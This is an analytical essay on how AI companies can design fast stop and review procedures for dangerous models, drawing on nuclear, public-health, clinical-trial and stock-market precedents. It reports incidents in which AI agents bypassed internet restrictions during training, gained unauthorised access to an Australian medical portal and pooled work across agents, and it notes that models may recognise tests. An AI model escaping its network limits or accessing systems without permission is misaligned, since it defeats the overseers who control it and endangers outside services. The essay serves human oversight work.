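OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to dismiss the most serious alerts. Carrying out the stop should add very little time, as the Chinese technology site IT Home reports that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. Even if OpenAI meets all these targets, the stop could come an hour after the activity began. The decisive step of the July intrusion took three minutes. To prevent harm that fast, a company has to block the action beforehand or let software stop the model without human approval.

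People also miss their targets. In September, when a model in training reached the internet, a reviewer was looking at the alert within about 18 minutes. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, so most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem.

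A worrying test result usually leaves more time, because the harm needs further steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only capabilities whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once it happened, people would feel it at once or nobody could repair it. That definition doesn't cover how soon the harm would follow from the capability. A terrorist with a model's help would still have to buy materials and do laboratory work, and could get no help from a model that had never left its developer's servers. Reviewers of an unreleased model can take weeks over the evidence if they put the hold in place first, but they lose that time once somebody publishes or steals the weights.

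The full review then has to last long enough for useful tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August finding on Astra was preliminary and that the final determination came 25 days later. A laboratory study of novices would probably take longer, since the novices have to learn and carry out the procedures.

Some invented figures show when another test is worth the wait. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model would cause $30 billion of harm on average, and that each day's delay costs $50 million. A five-day test would expose 70% of dangerous models and never wrongly accuse a safe one. Its expected benefit is

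0.05 × 0.70 × $30 billion = $1.05 billion,

for a delay that costs $250 million. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 1.6%. A further 30-day study that would expose half of the remaining dangerous models is then worth about $233 million and costs $1.5 billion in delay. The reviewers should skip it unless they can make the delay cheaper. If access for a few vetted security teams cut the cost to $5 million a day, and those teams added little risk, the longer study would be worthwhile again.

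### Giving authority in advance

A review body can meet the early deadlines if it has decided in advance who may act without it. Under one workable arrangement, a duty officer can alone impose a hold of up to 24 hours. A panel of three can extend the hold to 72 hours if two of them agree. The hold then lapses unless the full body of seven confirms it with at least three votes.

The duty officer can act on very weak evidence because the hold is so short. With the same invented figures, a one-day hold costs $50 million and might prevent $30 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance of preventing that harm is above one in 600. A company therefore shouldn't punish an officer whose honest suspicion proves wrong, since on these figures hundreds of needless holds would cost less than one missed danger. But if an officer imposed a hold every week, researchers would start looking for ways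 around the rota.

With the earlier assumptions about availability and an alternate for every seat, the three-member panel can gather two members within two hours 98% of the time, no more often than the full body can gather five. But when many people are away at once, such as on holidays, the panel can still meet 41% of the time, against 14% for the full body. The panel is also quicker to brief.

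OpenAI's 30-minute rule already gives on-call staff this kind of authority, but its fast track sets no deadlines for the steps that would follow.

### Fifteen minutes at a nuclear plant

Operators of US nuclear plants work to deadlines of this kind. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix E) require them to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the warning signs becoming available to plant operators. They must also be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. Under 10 CFR 50.72, they must notify the Commission immediately after notifying those authorities, and no later than an hour after the declaration.

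Emergency action levels make these times possible. These are measurable conditions, set in advance, and each corresponds to one of four emergency classes. Under a typical scheme, a plant that loses all alternating-current power to its emergency equipment for 15 minutes must declare a site area emergency, the second most serious class. The person in charge of the shift makes the decision by comparing the instruments with a table, without having to estimate the chance of a meltdown or reach a company director first.

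Appendix E also forbids operators to use the 15 minutes to fix the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. AI companies need the same rule. An engineer who fixes a network gap within half an hour may be tempted to close the alert, but a model that found one gap may have found others.

The condition that triggers action matters as much as the deadline. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found mistakes in how some alerts had been interpreted. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, its attempt at outside access was sometimes judged to have failed, even though its requests had reached outside services. A better condition would be "a request left the closed environment", which staff can check in a log without working out what the agent gained.

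Fifteen-minute classification suits incidents better than test results. A company can measure outgoing network requests directly, much as engineers measure voltage or radiation, but it cannot directly measure whether a model could attack hardened systems. Reactors also have automatic systems that can shut them down before anyone classifies the emergency. An AI company could likewise stop the job first and classify the event afterwards.

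### When nobody decides

Every temporary hold needs a default outcome, so that the model either goes ahead or stays stopped if no decision is made in time. Both defaults work reasonably well when everyone is prompt, so a useful way to compare them is to ask who could exploit each one by delaying.

| Default outcome | If the company delays | If the reviewers delay |
|---|---|---|
| The model proceeds | The company can free its model by withholding evidence until time runs out | Absent or overworked reviewers let through a model that nobody has examined |
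| The model stays stopped | The company loses time and sales through its own delay, so it has a reason to cooperate | A careful company waits through no fault of its own, and a reviewer can block a product by never voting |

The proposed US testing framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would let a developer proceed if the government missed its deadline. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI takes the opposite approach to training. It believes a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so a missing document would stop the run. The company would presumably still judge its own document, so it could accept a bad argument and continue.

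A better rule would pause the deadline only while the company owes evidence that the reviewers have requested. Suppose a company withholds its logs from hour 10 until the end of day 6. Under a 72-hour limit with no pauses, the hold would lapse before the reviewers had seen them. With the pause, the reviewers would still have 62 hours when the logs arrived, and their decision would be due about eight and a half days after the alarm.

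If document requests stop the clock, reviewers could prolong the review by asking for one more document every day. They should therefore have to list what they need within the first 24 hours, and a later request should stop the clock only if a majority supports it. Once reviewers have everything on the list, they are responsible for any further delay. If they then miss the deadline, the hold should lift only for uses that the company can stop again, such as internal research under extra monitoring. Release would still need a vote.

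Internal research is a poor fallback if the model has already escaped from an internal test, and the job should then stay off until someone has shown that the gap is closed. Business Standard quotes similar conditions from OpenAI for its September research hold, which was to last until the company had confirmed the repair and done further security testing. The hold lasted 11 days, according to IT Home. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

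### The WHO's emergency committees

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long used expert groups to help it make urgent decisions. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among states, its Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", with advice from a committee of outside experts.

| Outbreak | Committee met | Committee's advice | Emergency declared |
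|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 6–7 August 2014 | Declare | 8 August 2014 |
| COVID-19 | 22–23 January 2020; again on 30 January | Divided, then declare | 30 January 2020 |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022; again on 21 July | Don't declare, then no consensus | 23 July 2022 |

The Ebola committee took two days to give its view, but nobody asked for it until more than four months after the outbreak in Guinea became public knowledge in March. A stricter deadline for the experts would have saved almost no time. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving its panel 72 hours to decide but letting the chief executive choose when the 72 hours begin. They should begin when the alarm is raised, and any panel member should be able to call the meeting.

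In January 2020 the members were divided over COVID-19, then met again a week later and advised a declaration. It is hard to tell whether the week's delay mattered, because many governments did little even after the declaration. Adjourning for a few days is a reasonable response to a divided vote if the group sets the date of the next meeting and specifies the evidence it expects by then. An AI panel has the advantage that it can keep an unreleased model on hold in the meantime, which was not possible with the virus.

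The mpox case shows the value of separating advice from decision. The committee couldn't agree, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. If the rules had required consensus, he couldn't have done so. But a leader who can overrule experts might also use that power to reassure the world when they advise a warning. That risk is another reason for an AI company to let its chief executive stop a model alone but not release one alone.

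The WHO's temporary recommendations to governments expire after three months unless the Director-General renews or changes them. This suits advice about travel and trade, which becomes harmful if people keep following it after the outbreak has changed. Automatic expiry would be riskier for an AI hold, since a model doesn't become less capable during the hold. Its safeguards might improve in three months, but the company would have to show that before release.

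### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration and does not describe any company's practice. It uses the earlier invented case of the three software flaws and the suspected hint. This time the company has no fixed launch date, but copies of the model are running in other tests.

| Deadline | Evidence due | Decision due | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The test result, with all logs saved automatically | Software cuts the network access of every running copy | Access stays off |
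| 30 minutes | Whether the result is genuine, what is still running, and who has access | The duty officer imposes a 24-hour hold or records why the alarm is false | The hold begins |
| Hour 24 | Both testers' accounts and one repeat of the test without the hint | The panel of three extends the hold to hour 72, narrows it or lifts it | Internal work resumes under extra monitoring; release waits |
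| Hour 72 | Ten repeats without the hint, and specialists' views on how serious the flaws are | The full body confirms the hold and names the tests that could end it | Internal work resumes under extra monitoring; release waits |
| Day 10 | Results on recently disclosed flaws and on well-defended practice systems | The full body finds that the model has the capability, lacks it or may have it | The company treats the model as having it |
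| Day 20 | Tests of refusals, monitoring and containment; a report from outside evaluators | The full body decides whether vetted security teams may use the model | No outside access |
| Day 30 | The company's written case for release and any dissents | The full body allows release, restricts it or renews the hold for up to 30 days | The hold continues, and the company's board must hear why |

The single repeat at hour 24 can confirm the danger but can't rule it out. If the model finds such flaws without help in one run out of five, a single repeat will miss the ability 80% of the time. Ten independent repeats will all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A clean result on day 3 therefore gives the full body much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a clean result on day 1 could give the small panel.

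The votes on day 30 follow the rules suggested earlier for lifting a hold. Thirty days is ambitious but plausible. OpenAI took 27 days from its first announcement about Astra to release, although it was judging its own work and had plenty of engineers. Outside evaluators seeing the model for the first time might need longer, so they should have access by day 3, even though their report isn't due until day 20.

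Some duties can't wait for the review. The makers of the three pieces of software should hear about the flaws on the first day. If the case also falls under an incident-reporting law, that law's deadline runs separately and might expire before the panel decides. Companies can be slow to report incidents. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered on 11 August that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days later. The access dated from 18 June, so the company had spent 54 days without knowing there was anything to review.

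### Do drills help?

A company that adopted such a schedule would still have to find out whether its staff could follow it in the middle of the night. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test this with safety drills, which its Safety Advisory Group would call for, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The company wanted to practise "default" responses to foreseeable emergencies until they became "muscle memory", and to learn whether those responses would hold up under pressure from its own business and culture.

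In its 2025 version, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority, citing a shift to a "more durable approach of continuously red-teaming and assessing the effectiveness of our safeguards". Red-teaming means attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. This reason is partly convincing, because a yearly drill soon goes out of date at a company whose models and staff change every few months. By November 2026, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they were meant to be isolated from.

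But these attacks mainly test the barriers, whereas a drill tests what people do after a barrier fails. Red-teaming is suited to finding problems like the gap in September's network controls, but a drill is better suited to delays like the hours when a model ran while staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes close to this distinction, since its list of possible evidence for safeguards includes studies of whether people with the right expertise understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before serious harm occurs.

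Evidence from other fields on emergency training is mixed. Some of the best comes from maternity wards, where staff also face rare emergencies and have only minutes to respond. *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott et al., 2006) compared births at a Bristol hospital before and after it introduced yearly emergency training for all its maternity staff. The share of babies born in poor condition fell by about half, though other changes at the hospital could explain part of that. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand et al., 2020), a randomised trial of similar training across Scottish maternity units, found no effect on the same kind of outcome, and the units had more difficulty introducing the training than expected. Both studies measured babies' health, which depends on manual skill as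 well as decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about a panel that has to vote.

A drill can also reveal the right problem without leading to any change. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion among federal agencies over who was in charge. A few months later, many of the same problems appeared in the response to COVID-19.

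The most useful drill for an AI company would probably be small and unannounced. When an internal red team got past a barrier, the monitoring system would page the duty officer as usual, and somebody would record how long it took to stop the job. This would require few resources and test the part of the process that failed in September. The one serious risk is that staff who expect drills could mistake a real alarm for one. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI let a real intrusion continue because they had traced the alarm to a test. Staff should therefore have to stop the job before asking whether the alarm is a drill.

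## Which decisions should follow a fixed rule, and which need judgement?

An automatic rule fixes in advance what happens when a measured condition is met, so that nobody makes a fresh decision at the time. An example is an instruction that the person on duty must stop a job before asking whether the alarm is a drill. A panel's vote on a release is close to the opposite extreme, because its members can weigh anything they think relevant. Most of the arrangements that AI companies have tried combine automatic rules with judgement.

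The most obvious advantage of a rule is speed. Software can cut a model's network access within seconds of an alarm, while even a panel of three may take hours to gather. If engineers know in advance that a certain score will require better protection for the weights, they can also build it before a model reaches that score. Outsiders can later check whether the company did what it promised. A rule can also make decisions less vulnerable to commercial pressure, because the people who wrote it didn't yet know whose product the rule would delay.

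All this depends on the trigger measuring the right thing. If a company ties a hold to a model's score on a hacking exam, the score can overstate or understate the danger, and staff who want to avoid the hold can choose a version of the exam that is less likely to trigger it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would combine perplexity, its proposed basis for shared capability thresholds, with other evaluations. That makes the thresholds harder to game but less simple than a single number.

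Rules also fail in unforeseen situations. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that reliably predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In July, OpenAI's agents pooled their work in a way that thresholds written for a single model don't clearly cover.

### Formulas against experts

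Psychologists have long compared rules with judgement by having an expert and a formula predict the same outcome. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 such comparisons about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better in 63 of the studies, the experts did clearly better in 8, and there was little difference in the other 65. Greater experience didn't close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

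Unlike people, a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. An expert could overrule it when they know an important fact it leaves out, but people seem to see such exceptions more often than they occur. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with worse hires on average.

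This evidence may not carry over to dangerous AI models, because researchers could build those formulas only from many past cases with known outcomes. Nobody has a list of models that caused catastrophes. Suppose that companies have released 100 models without one. The highest risk per release, p, that is still compatible with this record at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%.

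A 3% chance of catastrophe with every release would be intolerable, but 100 releases without a catastrophe aren't enough to rule it out. This calculation also assumes that all models are equally risky, though the next one is probably more capable than any of those already released.

Experts also lack past disasters to learn from. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only where the world is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had practice with feedback. A reviewer who approves a model that then does no harm can't tell whether the judgement was good or the company was lucky. So the lack of past disasters weakens the case for using a formula, but it doesn't strengthen the case for relying on an expert.

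A review panel can combine a formula with judgement, even with no record of disasters to base the formula on. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas giving each factor equal weight often predict better than experts. Panel members could separately score whether the test was sound, how much the model would add to what attackers can already do, and how well the safeguards held up, then add the scores before any discussion. The total wouldn't decide the outcome, but members who wanted to approve a model with a bad total would have to say which fact the scores had left out.

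### OpenAI: a score set in advance, then judgement

OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before a test, so staff can't wait until they see a 70% result to decide that 70% is harmless. The Safety Advisory Group can still question the test itself when it makes its overall judgement, as Astra's developers did after the model got a perfect score.

The design is weak because a high score has no automatic consequence. OpenAI describes the group clearing a model whose automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. It doesn't say what must happen before the group clears a model that scored above them, and its list of options is open-ended. OpenAI could fix this by requiring a deep dive after every high score. The group would still interpret the results, but it couldn't skip the extra tests.

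One of OpenAI's triggers is unusually easy to measure. A model can reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development, as it would for a Critical cyber capability. OpenAI calls this trigger a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to be sure, it would have trained about three more generations before the halt applied. The framework's alternative trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning, but people would have to judge whether a model met that description.

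### Anthropic gives up its pause trigger

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to an automatic rule. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* described it in 2024 as a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safety measures. According to Semafor, under the policy Anthropic would also stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe.

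Anthropic had to apply such a threshold in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were releasing models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Anthropic's policy required stronger security and blocks on dangerous answers if the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. If the company couldn't put these in place at once, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone its launch.

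Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The written threshold had given safety staff firm grounds to ask for a delay at an awkward moment, but people still had to judge whether the model had crossed it.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the trigger with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

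The argument about competitors has some force, because if Anthropic stops and a less careful company takes the lead, the public may face the same danger with weaker safeguards. But the same argument could justify accepting almost any risk as long as one rival is reckless. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. That is a reason to make a rule binding on everyone, but it doesn't show that case-by-case judgement is better.

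Requiring certainty was also a poor rule, because nobody can be certain that a model is safe. Taken literally, the rule would have stopped every model above the threshold, so a company that expected to carry on would have had to reinterpret it. Anthropic could have kept a trigger with a less absolute condition, such as requiring the safeguards to pass a set of tests.

Without a fixed threshold, a reviewer who compares each new model with the last one may keep approving slightly riskier models as the danger adds up. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would realise this in time and then stop. A trigger written in advance would answer at least part of that objection.

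Anthropic still delayed a model after it dropped the trigger. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites a statement by Amodei that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That delay was far longer than the week in 2025. A company without a binding trigger can therefore still hold back a valuable model, but outsiders could not have known in advance that Anthropic would. The 2026 policy gives them only a rule about who must approve a decision that relies on what competitors are doing.

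### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Nine months after dropping one rule, Anthropic adopted another. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

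Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company, but only for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. His essay recommends 60 to 90 days, according to the Straits Times. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that this would be the starting length, that a government agency could extend it considerably, and that there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.

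A little arithmetic shows what a wait achieves. Suppose the next model would take R days of research at the old model's speed, and the new model makes research s times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes R/s days. With a wait of W days, shorter than R, it takes

W + (R − W)/s,

so the wait adds W × (1 − 1/s) days. The table uses R = 180.

| New model speeds research up by | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
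|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

The same wait slows research much more when AI has greatly sped it up. At 1.5 times the old speed, 14 days barely matters. At 10 times the old speed, a 14-day wait makes the work take about 70% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it take more than five times as long. This is a good property in a safety rule, because the rule holds self-improvement back most when it is fast and causes little delay otherwise. If each model depended on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, which would hardly count as a limit in the situation Amodei fears. The proposed law would allow four to six.

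Fourteen days may also be too short for the reviewers. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its preliminary finding on Astra to its final one. A model could therefore be working on its successor before anyone had established how dangerous it was. Sixty days would have been more than enough.

Counting the 14 days takes no judgement, but other parts of the rule do. Somebody has to decide whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project is about capability or safety. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, might serve as a safety monitor and also produce better training data. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself. Its author compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents, one of which twice did something the instructions prohibited. He thinks only restrictions built into software are reliable.

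Anthropic could fix this by having its software block capability teams' access to the new model until day 15 and log each exception for METR's embedded evaluators to check. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also drop the wait. Even so, the wait is easier to check than the pretraining delay of at least six weeks announced in the same essay. As Tech Trenches points out, no outsider saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin.

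### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

Medicine has worked out in detail how to combine a numerical limit with judgement. A large trial of a new drug may last for years. If the drug is saving lives, the patients on a placebo (a dummy treatment) should get it as soon as possible, and if it is killing people, the trial should stop. But if the doctors running the trial could see the results during the trial, they might stop enrolling patients or treat the two groups differently.

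The company or public body that pays for a clinical trial, called the sponsor, appoints an independent data monitoring committee, also known as a data and safety monitoring board. The committee usually consists of doctors who know the disease, plus at least one statistician. Researchers and the sponsor's staff can attend an open session about matters such as recruitment. After they leave, a statistician who isn't otherwise involved in running the trial shows the committee the results for each group. Patients, their doctors and the sponsor's managers normally don't see these results.

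The board then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If it recommends continuing, it usually doesn't share the figures behind its advice. The sponsor makes the final decision, much as OpenAI's leadership does after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Unlike OpenAI's leadership, the sponsor's managers don't know the interim results while the board is deliberating, so they have less reason to press for a particular answer.

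Repeated looks create a statistical problem. At each look, the statistician calculates a number, Z, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. If the drug does nothing, Z goes beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other only 5% of the time. That is the usual limit for a single test. With five separate trials of a useless drug, at least one would cross it with probability

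1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Five looks at one trial produce fewer false alarms than that, because each look includes the patients from earlier looks. If equal numbers of results arrive between looks, the correlation between Z at look j and at a later look k is √(j/k). Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that the chance of at least one false alarm over five such looks is about 14%. The table shows how this chance grows with each look, and gives the stricter limits O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979.

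| Look | New false alarms with a limit of 1.96 | Total so far | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Equivalent single-test level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The O'Brien-Fleming limit at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k). It is almost impossible to cross early, when there are few results and chance can produce a large difference. At the last look it is 2.04, close to the ordinary 1.96. The total chance of a false alarm over all five looks is 5%.

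### A trial that stopped nine months early

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial tested whether propranolol, a drug that slows the heart, would help people who had recently survived a heart attack. It enrolled 3,837 patients, and its board planned to look at the data seven times, with O'Brien-Fleming limits for stopping early. *Statistical aspects of early termination in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (DeMets and colleagues, 1984) reports that the test statistic, Z, was 2.24 at the second look, in October 1979. That would have been significant in an ordinary test, but the limit at that stage was 3.86, and the trial continued. Z stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 for the next three looks.

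In October 1981 it reached 2.82, above that look's limit of 2.23, and the trial stopped nine months early. Of the 1,921 patients on placebo, 188 had died (9.8%), compared with 138 of the 1,916 on propranolol (7.2%). In hindsight, a drawback of the strict limits was that patients kept taking a placebo for two years after the October 1979 look. But a trial that stopped at the first encouraging result might not have convinced other doctors. The Coronary Drug Project, an earlier heart trial, shows the danger of stopping too early. Its results for the drug clofibrate passed the ordinary 5% test at several early looks, yet by the end the death rates with clofibrate and placebo were almost identical.

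Boards treat the limits as guides because a limit usually covers only one outcome, while members also consider side effects, missing data and results from elsewhere. For instance, a Norwegian trial had reported in 1981 that fewer patients died on a similar drug, which made the propranolol result more believable. A board may continue past a limit if doctors still need to know whether the benefit lasts. It may also stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need for benefit, because gathering stronger evidence would mean giving more patients a drug that may hurt them.

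### What carries over to a model in training

AI companies also test repeatedly, checking saved versions of a model during training. Like the trial board, they could fix the number of checks and the limits in advance. They could also withhold the results from anyone responsible for the launch until reviewers have reached a view. Engineers need to know about faults to repair them, so the results couldn't be completely secret, but evaluators could keep one set of test tasks to themselves so that nobody trains the model on them.

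The statistics carry over less well. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so every new patient adds information about the same question, but a model changes between looks, so a clean result a fifth of the way through training is weak evidence about the finished model. If each look uses fresh tasks on a changed model, the false alarms may also be nearly independent, which would bring the chance of at least one over five looks closer to 23% than to 14%. A model, unlike a patient's heart, might also behave differently because it recognises a test.

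Very strict early limits would also be a mistake for an AI company, because a training run, unlike most trials, can be restarted after it is stopped. Suppose a test catches 70% of dangerous models with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If scores follow a normal distribution, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the share caught to about 44%. When missing a danger would do far more harm than a short hold, it makes more sense to keep the sensitive alarm and respond to it with a hold and a new test.

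The new test shouldn't automatically cancel the alarm either. If 5% of models are dangerous, one alarm raises the probability for this model to

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 42%.

If a second, independent test comes back clean, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability falls only to about 19%, nearly four times the original level. A rule that said "two out of three" or "the latest result counts" would hide this. The hold can be automatic, but someone has to think about why the tests disagreed.

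### Halting a market

Stock markets use a rule that leaves less to judgement. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two levels don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. If the fall reaches 20% at any time, trading stops for the rest of the day. No official has to decide whether investors are panicking, and the market reopens after a 15-minute halt without a vote.

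A 7% fall in prices halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to COVID-19. On 9 March the halt came within five minutes of the opening, too soon for any committee to have met. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. Its members had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts, but the rule did stop trading quickly and predictably, as its designers had promised.

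In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a version that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading under the rule and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the system. The limits were so close together that investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell as soon as prices neared them.

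An AI company could also change its behaviour to stay below a threshold. If a score of 80% meant a six-month freeze, managers would be tempted to release a version that scored 79%. A short hold followed by better tests gives them less reason to avoid the threshold than a long freeze would. Simple counts, such as outgoing network requests, computing power used and days since training ended, make better triggers than a proxy score.

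### Shutting down a reactor

On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within about ten seconds, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. An indicator light misled the operators because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water.

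Within five minutes the operators had sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. An instrument reading suggested that the system contained too much water, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling it. About half of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators, or their supervisors, had left the emergency cooling on.

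Human judgement also helped that morning. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had recently arrived worked out that the valve might be open and had another valve closed to stop the leak. No automatic system had done this, so the accident isn't a reason to remove people from the control room. The operators' error was to switch off a protection because they misunderstood the plant's condition and hadn't checked their view against other evidence. The regulator later told plants to keep such pumps running until temperature and pressure readings met stated conditions.

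AI companies could treat an automatic stop in the same way and write down the readings that must be normal before anyone restarts a job. OpenAI's Control Room also borrows a principle from reactors. At plants like Three Mile Island, electric power holds the control rods above the core, so a power failure lets them drop and stops the reaction. Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that all requests for model output in research jobs are refused if Control Room becomes unavailable.

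Control Room gives every research job an identity number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. Once a monitor reports the job, further requests fail. This stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often. Jobs that use agents must also have an approved safety case, so Control Room combines an automatic stop with an earlier human judgement about whether the job should run. It can't undo what a model did before the stop. At Three Mile Island, the shutdown also worked, but heat remaining in the core caused the damage afterwards.

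### Choosing between a rule and a judgement

Whether a decision should be automatic depends on how measurable its trigger is, how fast harm could come and how easily the action can be undone. A trigger is measurable enough if two people looking at the same record would agree on whether it had occurred. How easily an action can be undone depends on its effects on outsiders as well as on the company, because switching off a model that hospitals rely on may be easy for the company but dangerous for patients.

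| Decision | How measurable is the trigger? | How fast could harm come? | How cheaply can someone undo the action? | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut network access after an unauthorised request | Very; the request is in a log | Minutes | Cheaply, by restarting the job | Automatic |
| Order deeper tests after a high score | The score is exact, though it is a proxy | Usually weeks, if the model stays on hold | The company loses only the time and cost of testing | Automatic |
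| Keep a new model from helping to build its successor | The calendar is clear, the exceptions less so | Months now, perhaps days later | Access is easy to restore; lost research time isn't | Fixed period, with outsiders checking exceptions |
| Find that a model has a Critical capability | Poorly | Usually weeks, if the model stays on hold | Reviewers can change the finding | Judgement on results from tests fixed in advance |
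| Withdraw a model that many people rely on | Varies | Hours to months | Easily for the company, less so for users | Automatic limits on the dangerous use; judgement on full withdrawal |
| Publish a model's weights | Poorly | Soon after publication | Nobody can undo it | Judgement, with a demanding vote |

When these considerations conflict, it often helps to split the decision. For example, an alarm about a released model may need a fast response but be hard to interpret. Software can then block the suspicious accounts for an hour while people decide whether to restrict everyone else. Deleting a model's weights should require a deliberate decision even when the trigger is clear, because deleting them on a false alarm would destroy years of work, and cutting off access would usually protect the public just as quickly.

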